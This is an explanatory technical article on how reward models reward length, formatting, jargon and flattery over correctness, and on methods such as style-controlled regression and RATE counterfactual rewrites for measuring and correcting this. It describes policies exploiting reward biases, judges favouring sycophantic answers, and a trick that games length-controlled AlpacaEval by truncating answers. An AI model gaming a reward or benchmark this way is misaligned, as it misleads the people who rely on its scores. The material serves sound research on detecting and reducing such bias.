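# Measuring and reducing reward models' reliance on style over substance

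## How reward models come to reward style

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in place of human judges because no team of people could rate all the answers a language model produces during training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict these picks. A well-known weakness of these models is that they tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer, use bullet points or sound confident, whether or not the answers are right.

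### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that an annotator chose and the answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The reward model is a function r(x, y), usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

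P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.10 gives 75% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the parameters of r to make this loss as small as possible:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

Here E is the average over all pairs in the dataset and log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing, so using any property of the text that helps predict the choice will lower the loss. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt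 therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This means a score of 4.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Developers use the finished reward model on a policy, the language model whose answers they want to improve. The simplest use is best-of-N: the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

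E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy at the start, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first has moved from the second. The number β sets the price of moving. In Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), *Reward Bias Substitution*, the solution appears in closed form: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Reward sits in the exponent, so when β is small a modest error in the score produces a large change in what the policy writes.

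### Style and substance

The substance of an answer is its correctness, reasoning and relevance to the request. Style covers features that can change while the claims and reasoning stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. Style reliance is how much a reward model's score changes with style when substance stays fixed.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one openly available reward model scored three single-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The correct sentence scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's. This example covers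 one prompt and one model, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't measure how common it is.

Style is easier to separate from substance in some cases than in others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) turns a sentence listing three benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same benefits, which changes almost nothing but the formatting. In its example for length, the longer version of a sentence on exercise also adds two new claims, that people should train for at least 30 minutes daily and that cortisol levels fall.

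Length is hard to classify as style or substance, because extra words often carry information. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as contributing directly to quality, through completeness, and also as a proxy for other features such as hedging and flattery. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a model for images and text whose answers became shorter during reinforcement learning even as its accuracy reward rose. Many of the short answers were incomplete, and the developers had to add a length term to the reward to stop the decline. Whether structure improves an answer depends on the task. Numbered steps help someone who is installing software but get in the way of an argument that needs connected prose. Expressed confidence is even harder to classify, because deleting "probably" from a sentence changes its tone and also removes information about how far to trust the claim.

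People may also want both substance and style. If two recipes are equally good and one has a clear ingredient list, a reader has good reason to pick that one, and a reward model is right to score it higher. Rewarding style becomes a problem when style adds more to the score than correctness does.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented case, that a reward model adds up fixed weights for three features. Among pairs that differ only in correctness, annotators choose the correct answer 75% of the time. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the weight gives ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. Among pairs that differ only in length they choose the longer answer 65% of the time, which gives ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Formatting has the same 65% and the same weight. (The rate is not far-fetched: Bharadwaj and colleagues found almost exactly this figure for list formatting in one real dataset.)

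| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain, wrong | 0 |
| Long, wrong | 0.62 |
| Plain, correct | 1.10 |
| Long and formatted, wrong | 1.24 |
| Long and formatted, correct | 2.34 |

Correctness has the largest weight, and the model's ranking matches the majority of annotators on every kind of pair in the data. Yet the model scores the long, formatted, wrong answer above the plain correct one, 1.24 to 1.10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference predicts a 53% chance that a person would prefer the wrong answer. No annotator in the example compared those two kinds of answer, so the prediction depends on the assumption that the effects of correctness, length and formatting are additive. Real preferences may not work this way, because a reader who has spotted the error may stop caring about the bullet points.

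Even a lead of 0.14 can cause many errors when the reward is used to select among answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and, independently, one in five is long and formatted while the rest are plain. With best-of-4, a reward for correctness alone would return a wrong answer about 6% of the time, when all four are wrong. The reward in the table would do so 27% of the time. Sampling 16 answers lowers this to 16%, because a larger pool more often contains a correct answer that is also long and formatted, but a reward for correctness alone would then almost never return a wrong answer.

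Policy training divides the same scores by β and exponentiates them. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the plain correct answer, relative to the plain wrong one, by 9, and those of the long, formatted, wrong answer by about 12. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 59,000 and 238,000. The factor for the long wrong answer is therefore about a third larger than the correct answer's at β = 0.5 and four times as large at β = 0.1, even though the reward model is the same.

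### Taste, imbalance and amplification

A weight of 0.62 on formatting can arise in three ways. One is that annotators like formatting. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in seven datasets. They extracted features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, then fitted a logistic regression of the annotator's choice on each feature, holding the difference in word count constant. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Reddit users also favoured informal language and jokes, while annotators of two research datasets disfavoured them.

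These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features caused the choices. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the 19 points describe what people like when correctness matters little. A reward model may apply the same preferences to questions where correctness matters a lot. A preference for a confident tone can do more direct harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues in which raters preferred assertive text and were less likely to notice factual errors in it.

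A reward model can also learn to reward formatting that annotators had no preference for. Suppose a strong language model wrote one answer in every pair and a weak one wrote the other. If the strong model is right more often and also uses more headings, headings will predict the annotators' choices even if the annotators never noticed them. Movva and colleagues note that a reward model can learn a feature that didn't cause those choices. Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem with test sets for reward models, whose builders often take the better answer from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model. The imbalance may be slight, as in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, where chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

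Reward models can come to rely strongly on style from weak patterns in their training data, which suggests that something in the training itself contributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of answers rewritten to differ in a single feature, such as padding, vagueness or flattery. People slightly disfavoured the answers with the feature (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as shortcut learning, in which the model learns superficial cues that predict the labels instead of what makes an answer good.

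A reward model may come to reward style partly because it can detect length directly from the text, while judging correctness often takes knowledge it lacks. In the worked example, suppose the model can tell which of two answers is correct only 80% of the time. Annotators will then agree with its guess in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of pairs, and the weight on apparent correctness drops from 1.10 to 0.62. The weights on length and formatting stay the same, so length alone now counts for as much as apparent correctness. If longer answers in the data are also correct more often, length will gain extra weight as a substitute for the missing knowledge.

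### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more comparisons does not remove the preference for length, because the preference does not come from sampling noise. More data only makes the estimate of it more precise. In the worked example, 100 pairs that differ only in length would estimate the weight of 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.21, and 10,000 pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

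Accidental imbalance is worse, because the data may not show which feature annotators preferred. Suppose that in every pair the correct answer is also the longer one, and that annotators choose it 75% of the time. A model can fit these choices equally well with a weight of 1.10 on correctness and none on length, 1.10 on length and none on correctness, or any split of the 1.10 between them. The loss is the same for all of these weightings, whether there are a thousand pairs or ten million. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that preference data leave the reward underdetermined regardless of sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

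Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, identical except for the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. For a given task and model size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. The disagreement persisted in larger models, although the largest had only 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment did not isolate style, but it shows that high accuracy on familiar pairs does not determine which answers a reward model will favour when a policy produces unfamiliar ones.

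A different kind of data would help, such as pairs in which the plain answer is right and the elaborate one is wrong. Other remedies change the training procedure or adjust the scores afterwards. Reducing reliance on style is not enough by itself, since a model that gave every answer the same score would not rely on style but would be useless. Stronger corrections are not always better either. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the policy's answers became shorter and its accuracy on trivia questions fell. A remedy therefore has to make the score depend less on style when the substance stays the same, while ensuring that the score still tracks substance.

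## Correlations between style and scores in existing data

The easiest way to look for style reliance is to check how well the length or formatting of existing answers predicts their scores. This needs no new annotation or rewritten text. The same approach works on human votes, and the operators of public leaderboards use it to adjust their rankings of language models.

### Length in early reward models

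In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how reward relates to answer length in reward models trained on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic dialogue, in which a language model wrote the rejected answers after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and computed the correlation between length and reward. They then trained a policy on each reward model.

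| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and reward among eight answers | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after policy training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

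WebGPT's labels have the weakest preference for long answers, yet the scores of the reward model trained on it correlate most strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair during training. On most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. In most pairs with large gaps, the longer answer scored higher, and these pairs included most of the model's confident mistakes.

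The last row of the table comes from grouping answers by length in 20-token ranges and comparing the average reward within each group before and after policy training. Improvements unrelated to length would have raised rewards within the groups, but on WebGPT they hardly rose. However, the answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, so the 2% figure is based on few comparable answers. A second run that kept the policy closer to its starting point gave 15%. The figure for Stack may be high partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

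Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. Training with the learned reward models gave win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by preventing repetitive padding, because the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51% without it.

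### Adjusting for style with regression

A regression can estimate how a comparison would have come out if both answers had had the same style. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The site's basic ranking gives each language model a strength β and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so that the probability of A's answer beating B's is σ(β_A − β_B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds a term for the difference in style:

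P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

The vector z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in use of headings, bold type and lists, and γ contains a weight for each feature. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together from all the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

As an invented example, suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, A's answers are always one unit longer, and the weight estimated from the other votes is 0.5 per unit of length. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 inside the logistic function. Subtracting 0.5 for length leaves −0.09, or a win rate of 48%, so B now ranks slightly ahead. The other votes are needed to estimate the weight because votes between A and B alone could not separate a preference for A from a preference for length.

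LMSYS reported that style had a strong effect and that controlling for it changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the controls to the number of emojis and to sentiment, measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena still maintains style-controlled results for text. A staff member updated them after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published data lacked a recent Gemini model.

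Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to an automatic judge. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a language model m and to a baseline b, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates how likely it is that m's answer is the better one. They modelled these judgments as

P(m preferred) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x).

The first difference compares the two models' general strength. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, a few hundred extra words matter less when the gap is already large. The last term accounts for the difficulty d_x of each instruction. Setting Δ to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate.

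The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate through length. Before it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on human feedback, as one would expect if that training had taught them to write at length. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07. Arena's rankings didn't control for style at that point, so the closer match suggests that the automatic judge had favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't show that style no longer affects the corrected ranking.

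Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. A regression fitted to these answers attributes the failures to their shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. The answers scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still used the length-controlled win rate in *One Bias After Another* to judge answers selected by corrected reward models.

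Both methods rank policies, and their style weights describe the tastes of Arena's voters or of GPT-4 Turbo. The same regression can be run on a reward model by putting its scores in place of the votes. For two answers to one prompt,

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = γ · (f(A) − f(B)) + δ · (q(A) − q(B)) + error,

where f measures style features and q measures quality, such as whether the answer is correct. Ordinary linear regression is enough, because the outcome is a number and not a choice. The weight γ estimates how many points a unit of style adds among answers of equal measured quality. Lamparth and colleagues define a closely related quantity, linear reliance, as the weights in the best linear approximation of the reward by a set of features. They stress that these weights depend on the answers in the sample as well as on the reward model. The weights can therefore change when training leads the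 policy to write different answers.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Researchers can compute the correlation between length and reward over all answers to all prompts at once, or compute it separately for each prompt's answers and average the results. The two methods can give completely different results. In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers to a factual question and three to a request for an essay.

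| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.4 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1.7 |
| Factual question | 300 | 2.0 |
| Essay request | 300 | 1.0 |
| Essay request | 400 | 1.3 |
| Essay request | 500 | 1.6 |

Within each prompt, every extra 100 words adds 0.3 points, and the correlation is 1. Pooled over all six answers, the correlation is exactly 0, because the essay answers are longer but score lower overall. That difference in scores may mean nothing, since scores are comparable only within a prompt. The pooled correlation mixes these arbitrary differences between prompts with the effect of length.

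Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the within-prompt relationship. In the example, best-of-3 picks the longest answer both times. The slope in the pooled data is zero, so a correction based on it would subtract nothing and leave both choices unchanged.

If length and reward follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, the highest-reward answer of N is on average ρ · m_N standard deviations longer than the mean, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. At the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, best-of-8 would pick answers about one standard deviation longer than the mean. At a correlation of 0.10, best-of-64 would pick answers only 0.23 standard deviations longer.

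The second correlation is typical of the newer measurements by Fein and colleagues, who used five reward models (four recent and one older) to score 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The pooled correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. The within-prompt values ranged from −0.06 for one of the recent models to 0.17 for the older one. These are far below the figures from 2023, although the prompts and the policy that generated the answers also differed.

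Fein and colleagues then applied a length calibration by Huang and colleagues to the same scores. It reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Someone who checked only the pooled figure would have concluded that the calibration had almost removed the dependence on length. The within-prompt average can also mislead, because if a reward model favours long answers on half the prompts and short ones on the other half, its correlations could average zero even though length affected its choice on every prompt.

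### Traces of the model that wrote the answer

Language models also have habits of wording, which are harder to measure than length or formatting. Fein and colleagues measured these habits indirectly, by estimating how typical an answer is of a given language model. They took 2,400 user prompts, each with two answers drawn from a pool of 24 language models, and had ten language models compute the log-probability of every answer per byte of text. Almost any language model gives fluent, predictable text a high probability, so they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value. A positive difference means that the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. They then correlated these differences with the scores that the five reward models gave to the 4,800 answers.

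The correlations were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance in reward ranks they account for, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for the larger ones.

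The reward models didn't always favour the language model they were built from. Scores from the reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with how typical an answer was of Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.37 with how typical it was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up familiar styles from preference data, in which the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common. Another explanation is that answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were better. The study did not hold correctness or usefulness constant, and it pooled answers across prompts, so differences in score level between prompts may have affected the correlations.

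In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on overlapping random parts of a preference dataset, so that each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups gave to the annotator's choice. They used the difference to measure memorisation, since a large difference means that the models predicted the choice well only after seeing it. They did this for two datasets, then fitted a small neural network to predict memorisation from 84 features of the answers and data about the users and the language models that wrote the answers.

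In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the authorship of each answer was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to score some language models' answers higher, and they had to memorise the pairs in which a model that usually lost had won. The higher scores were partly justified, because people also tended to prefer those models. In the second dataset, Community, all the answers to a prompt came from the same language model, so authorship couldn't be a predictor. There the reward models memorised the choices of users from a second wave of recruitment, which had targeted people with less formal education.

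On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers, and they learned exceptions only when these were in the training data. Some of the most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM had very short chosen answers, sometimes a single word. A reward model can therefore look less dependent on length on its training pairs than it is on new answers, so a correlation between length and score computed on training data may be too low.

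Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and make no causal claim. Each estimate for unseen pairs is based on only five models. The reward models had one billion parameters, though a smaller rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### When style and quality occur together

When style and quality occur together in the data, correlations between style and scores cannot show what a reward model responds to. Suppose a reward model gives 1.10 points for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, long answers will average 0.77 points and short ones 0.55. Scores will therefore correlate with length even though length doesn't affect them. Subtracting the 0.22 difference from every long answer to "correct" the scores would introduce a length penalty, because correct long answers would then score 0.88 and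 correct short ones 1.10.

The correlation could also be zero even though the model relies on length. If the long answers were 50% accurate and the short ones 70%, and the model added 0.22 points for length, both groups would have an average score of 0.77.

Including correctness in the regression solves both cases, but it requires someone to know which answers are correct, and the open-ended requests that make up much of Arena's traffic often have no correctness label. Arena acknowledges that its sentiment analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Similarly, if a language model writes longer answers because it covers more of what the user asked, length control will remove some of the credit for doing so. Singhal and colleagues' division of the reward gain also attributes to length any improvement in completeness that came with longer answers. One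 way to avoid this problem is to change an answer's style while keeping its content the same, and then score both versions.

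## Counterfactual pairs that change one feature of style

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. For example, a reward model might score a paragraph and then the same paragraph broken into bullet points. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the two scores is the effect of the bullet points on that answer's score. Averaging the difference over many answers gives the effect of bullet points on the reward model's scores in general.

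A language model usually writes the second version, following an instruction such as "make the answer longer and change nothing else." Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, paid only about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. But language models tend to change other things as well.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

Whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its score, so Reber and colleagues used this feature to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and vice versa.

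GPT-4o rewrote a review that began with "It" and had typos in 30% of its words. The new version began with "Great", but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole 2-point difference came from the typos. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed that difference to whether the review started with a vowel.

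Across the dataset, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, and so did the difference in average score between the two groups of original reviews. Comparing each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many typos they added.

### The RATE estimator

This double rewriting is the basis of RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Write Re₁(y) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re₀(y) for one that lacks it. If the original answer had the feature, its contribution to the estimate is

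r(Re₁(Re₀(y))) − r(Re₀(y)).

If the original lacked the feature, the contribution is

r(Re₁(y)) − r(Re₀(Re₁(y))).

In both cases the version with the feature comes first, and the original answer's own score does not appear. Averaging the first expression over the n₁ answers that had the feature gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Averaging the second over the n₀ answers that lacked it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall average treatment effect (ATE) combines them in proportion to their numbers:

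ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

The ATT and ATU can differ. For example, shortening a long answer might cost little even if lengthening a short one gains a lot.

To see why the method works, suppose the score is a sum g(w, z) + h(ξ). Here w is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything it may alter by accident, such as spelling. For an answer that had the feature, a single rewrite gives

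r(y) − r(Re₀(y)) = [g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + [h(ξ) − h(ξ′)],

where ξ is the original's spelling and ξ′ the rewriter's. The first bracket is the effect of the feature and the second is the error. RATE replaces the original with a second rewrite, whose accidental properties are ξ″:

r(Re₁(Re₀(y))) − r(Re₀(y)) = [g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + [h(ξ″) − h(ξ′)].

If the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change whether it adds or removes the feature, ξ″ and ξ′ have the same distribution and the second bracket averages to zero. The error from single rewrites can also cancel in the ATE, but only by chance. When half the answers have the feature, this error equals half the difference in average h between the originals with the feature and those without it. In the vowel test that difference was large because only one group had typos.

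Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. They stress that these are sufficient conditions. They also tested RATE on a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is and should not be affected by length. As they increased the share of long reviews in the data that were positive, RATE's estimate of length's effect stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly negative.

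### An example with real scores

The following scores from the reward model ArmoRM are based on eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and plain-language answers. GPT-4o lengthened the short answers and shortened the long ones, then reversed the change. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and differences were taken before rounding.

| Subject | Original | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Effect of length, single rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
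|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting games | Short | 116.7 | 154.6 | 147.4 | +37.9 | +7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 133.9 | 173.5 | 163.3 | +39.7 | +10.3 |
| Aluminium foil | Short | 78.6 | 95.4 | 104.1 | +16.8 | −8.7 |
| Communism | Short | 106.4 | 128.3 | 120.8 | +21.9 | +7.5 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 140.2 | 132.6 | 125.1 | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| Gravity | Long | 79.4 | 77.7 | 83.1 | +1.7 | +5.4 |
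| The website Digg | Long | 137.1 | 113.3 | 109.9 | +23.8 | −3.4 |
| Hurricanes | Long | 135.2 | 134.3 | 139.7 | +0.9 | +5.4 |

For the four short answers, the average effect of length is 29.1 with single rewrites and 4.1 with RATE. For the four long answers, it is 8.5 and 0.0. The average across all eight falls from 18.8 to 2.0. The answer about shooting games shows how this can happen. The original has no capital letters and repeats a word, and GPT-4o tidied the prose while lengthening it. Shortening the tidied answer removed only 7.3 of the 37.9 points it had gained. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, since the standard error of the RATE average is about 2.6.

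On full datasets, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than by comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined OffsetBias, a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, length bias fell less than the comparison of averages indicated, and the correction may have made the model penalise complexity.

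### Five features compared with human choices

RATE estimates how much a feature changes the score but not whether people would approve of the change. Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgements. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. They generated queries that express an opinion to test sycophancy, and used questions about research on language processing to test vagueness.

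GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less of it. The two rewrites formed the pair. RATE uses this procedure for answers that lack the feature, but here it was applied to every answer. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, scored the pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also compared the two versions directly. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human label.

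With Δᵢ for the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair i, the two main measures are

skew = share of pairs with Δᵢ > 0,

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

Miscalibration should be as low as possible. Skew should match the rate at which people choose the version with more of the feature, which need not be 50%.

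| Feature | Skew of reward models | Human rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% | About 41% |

Average miscalibration was 39.4%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, which looks neutral without the human rate for comparison, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, a disagreement that skew alone doesn't show.

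The low miscalibration for structure mostly reflects how often both reward models and people choose the structured version. If a model and a human majority each chose it 89.5% of the time independently, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs, slightly more than the observed 15%. For jargon, the same calculation gives 49%, so the reward models agreed with people no more often than independent choices would have.

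The language models acting as judges had different weaknesses. They chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and they were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness.

Skew also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose one reward model adds 0.05 points for a list in every pair, while another adds 2 points in 60% of pairs and subtracts 2 in the rest. The first has a skew of 100% and an average effect of 0.05 points, and the second has a skew of 60% and an average effect of 0.4 points. This may partly explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found a clear preference for length while Reber and colleagues found a small effect. The two studies also used different reward models and different answers.

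The human labels are a weak point, especially for length. With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Annotator agreement was also low. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Average agreement ranged from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness. Three people choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes voted for a tie, so agreement on length and sycophancy (74.1%) was about what chance would produce.

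Overall, people preferred the shorter versions by more than chance would explain. But if that preference were equally strong in every pair and the labels were otherwise random, two panels of three people would disagree on 45% of the pairs. Some of the miscalibration for length may therefore be noise in the labels. Annotators agreed most on vagueness, but for that feature they were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

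### From training data to reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A reward model that learned the 65.5% rate in the data exactly would give structure a weight of 0.64 points. It would then prefer the structured version in every pair that was otherwise identical, so its skew would be 100%. The skew of 89.5% therefore does not show that the reward models exaggerated the preference in the data.

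The evidence for jargon is stronger, because the reward models' preference for it conflicts with people's. Annotators of the training data slightly favoured answers with jargon, but people who compared two versions of the same answer mostly rejected it. One explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary data, whereas GPT-4o added it to the counterfactual answers without making them more expert. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two answers.

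Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each feature in both versions of an answer and correlated the difference with the choice. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people tended to choose the version with less of a feature and the reward model the version with more. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences than of human ones, which is true of the sizes of the correlations but ignores their signs. A reward model that exaggerated people's preferences threefold would have a correlation of −0.36. The averages also combine features that differ, and people strongly favoured structure despite their negative average.

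### Searching for features nobody listed

Testing five features this way can't reveal biases toward other features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features as well. They defined a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score but makes an answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark at the time.

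Wang and colleagues ran the search separately for each of 20 prompt topics, such as workplace emails or conspiracy theories. Six language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt and proposed features that distinguished high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. To steer this model towards undesirable features, the researchers reversed the scores it saw and asked what the answers that appeared to score low had in common.

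A rewriter added each proposed feature to a sample of answers, and the reward model and the judge compared the versions. The program kept the features that best combined a large gain in score with a low approval rate from the judge. A language model proposed variations on these, and the cycle repeated.

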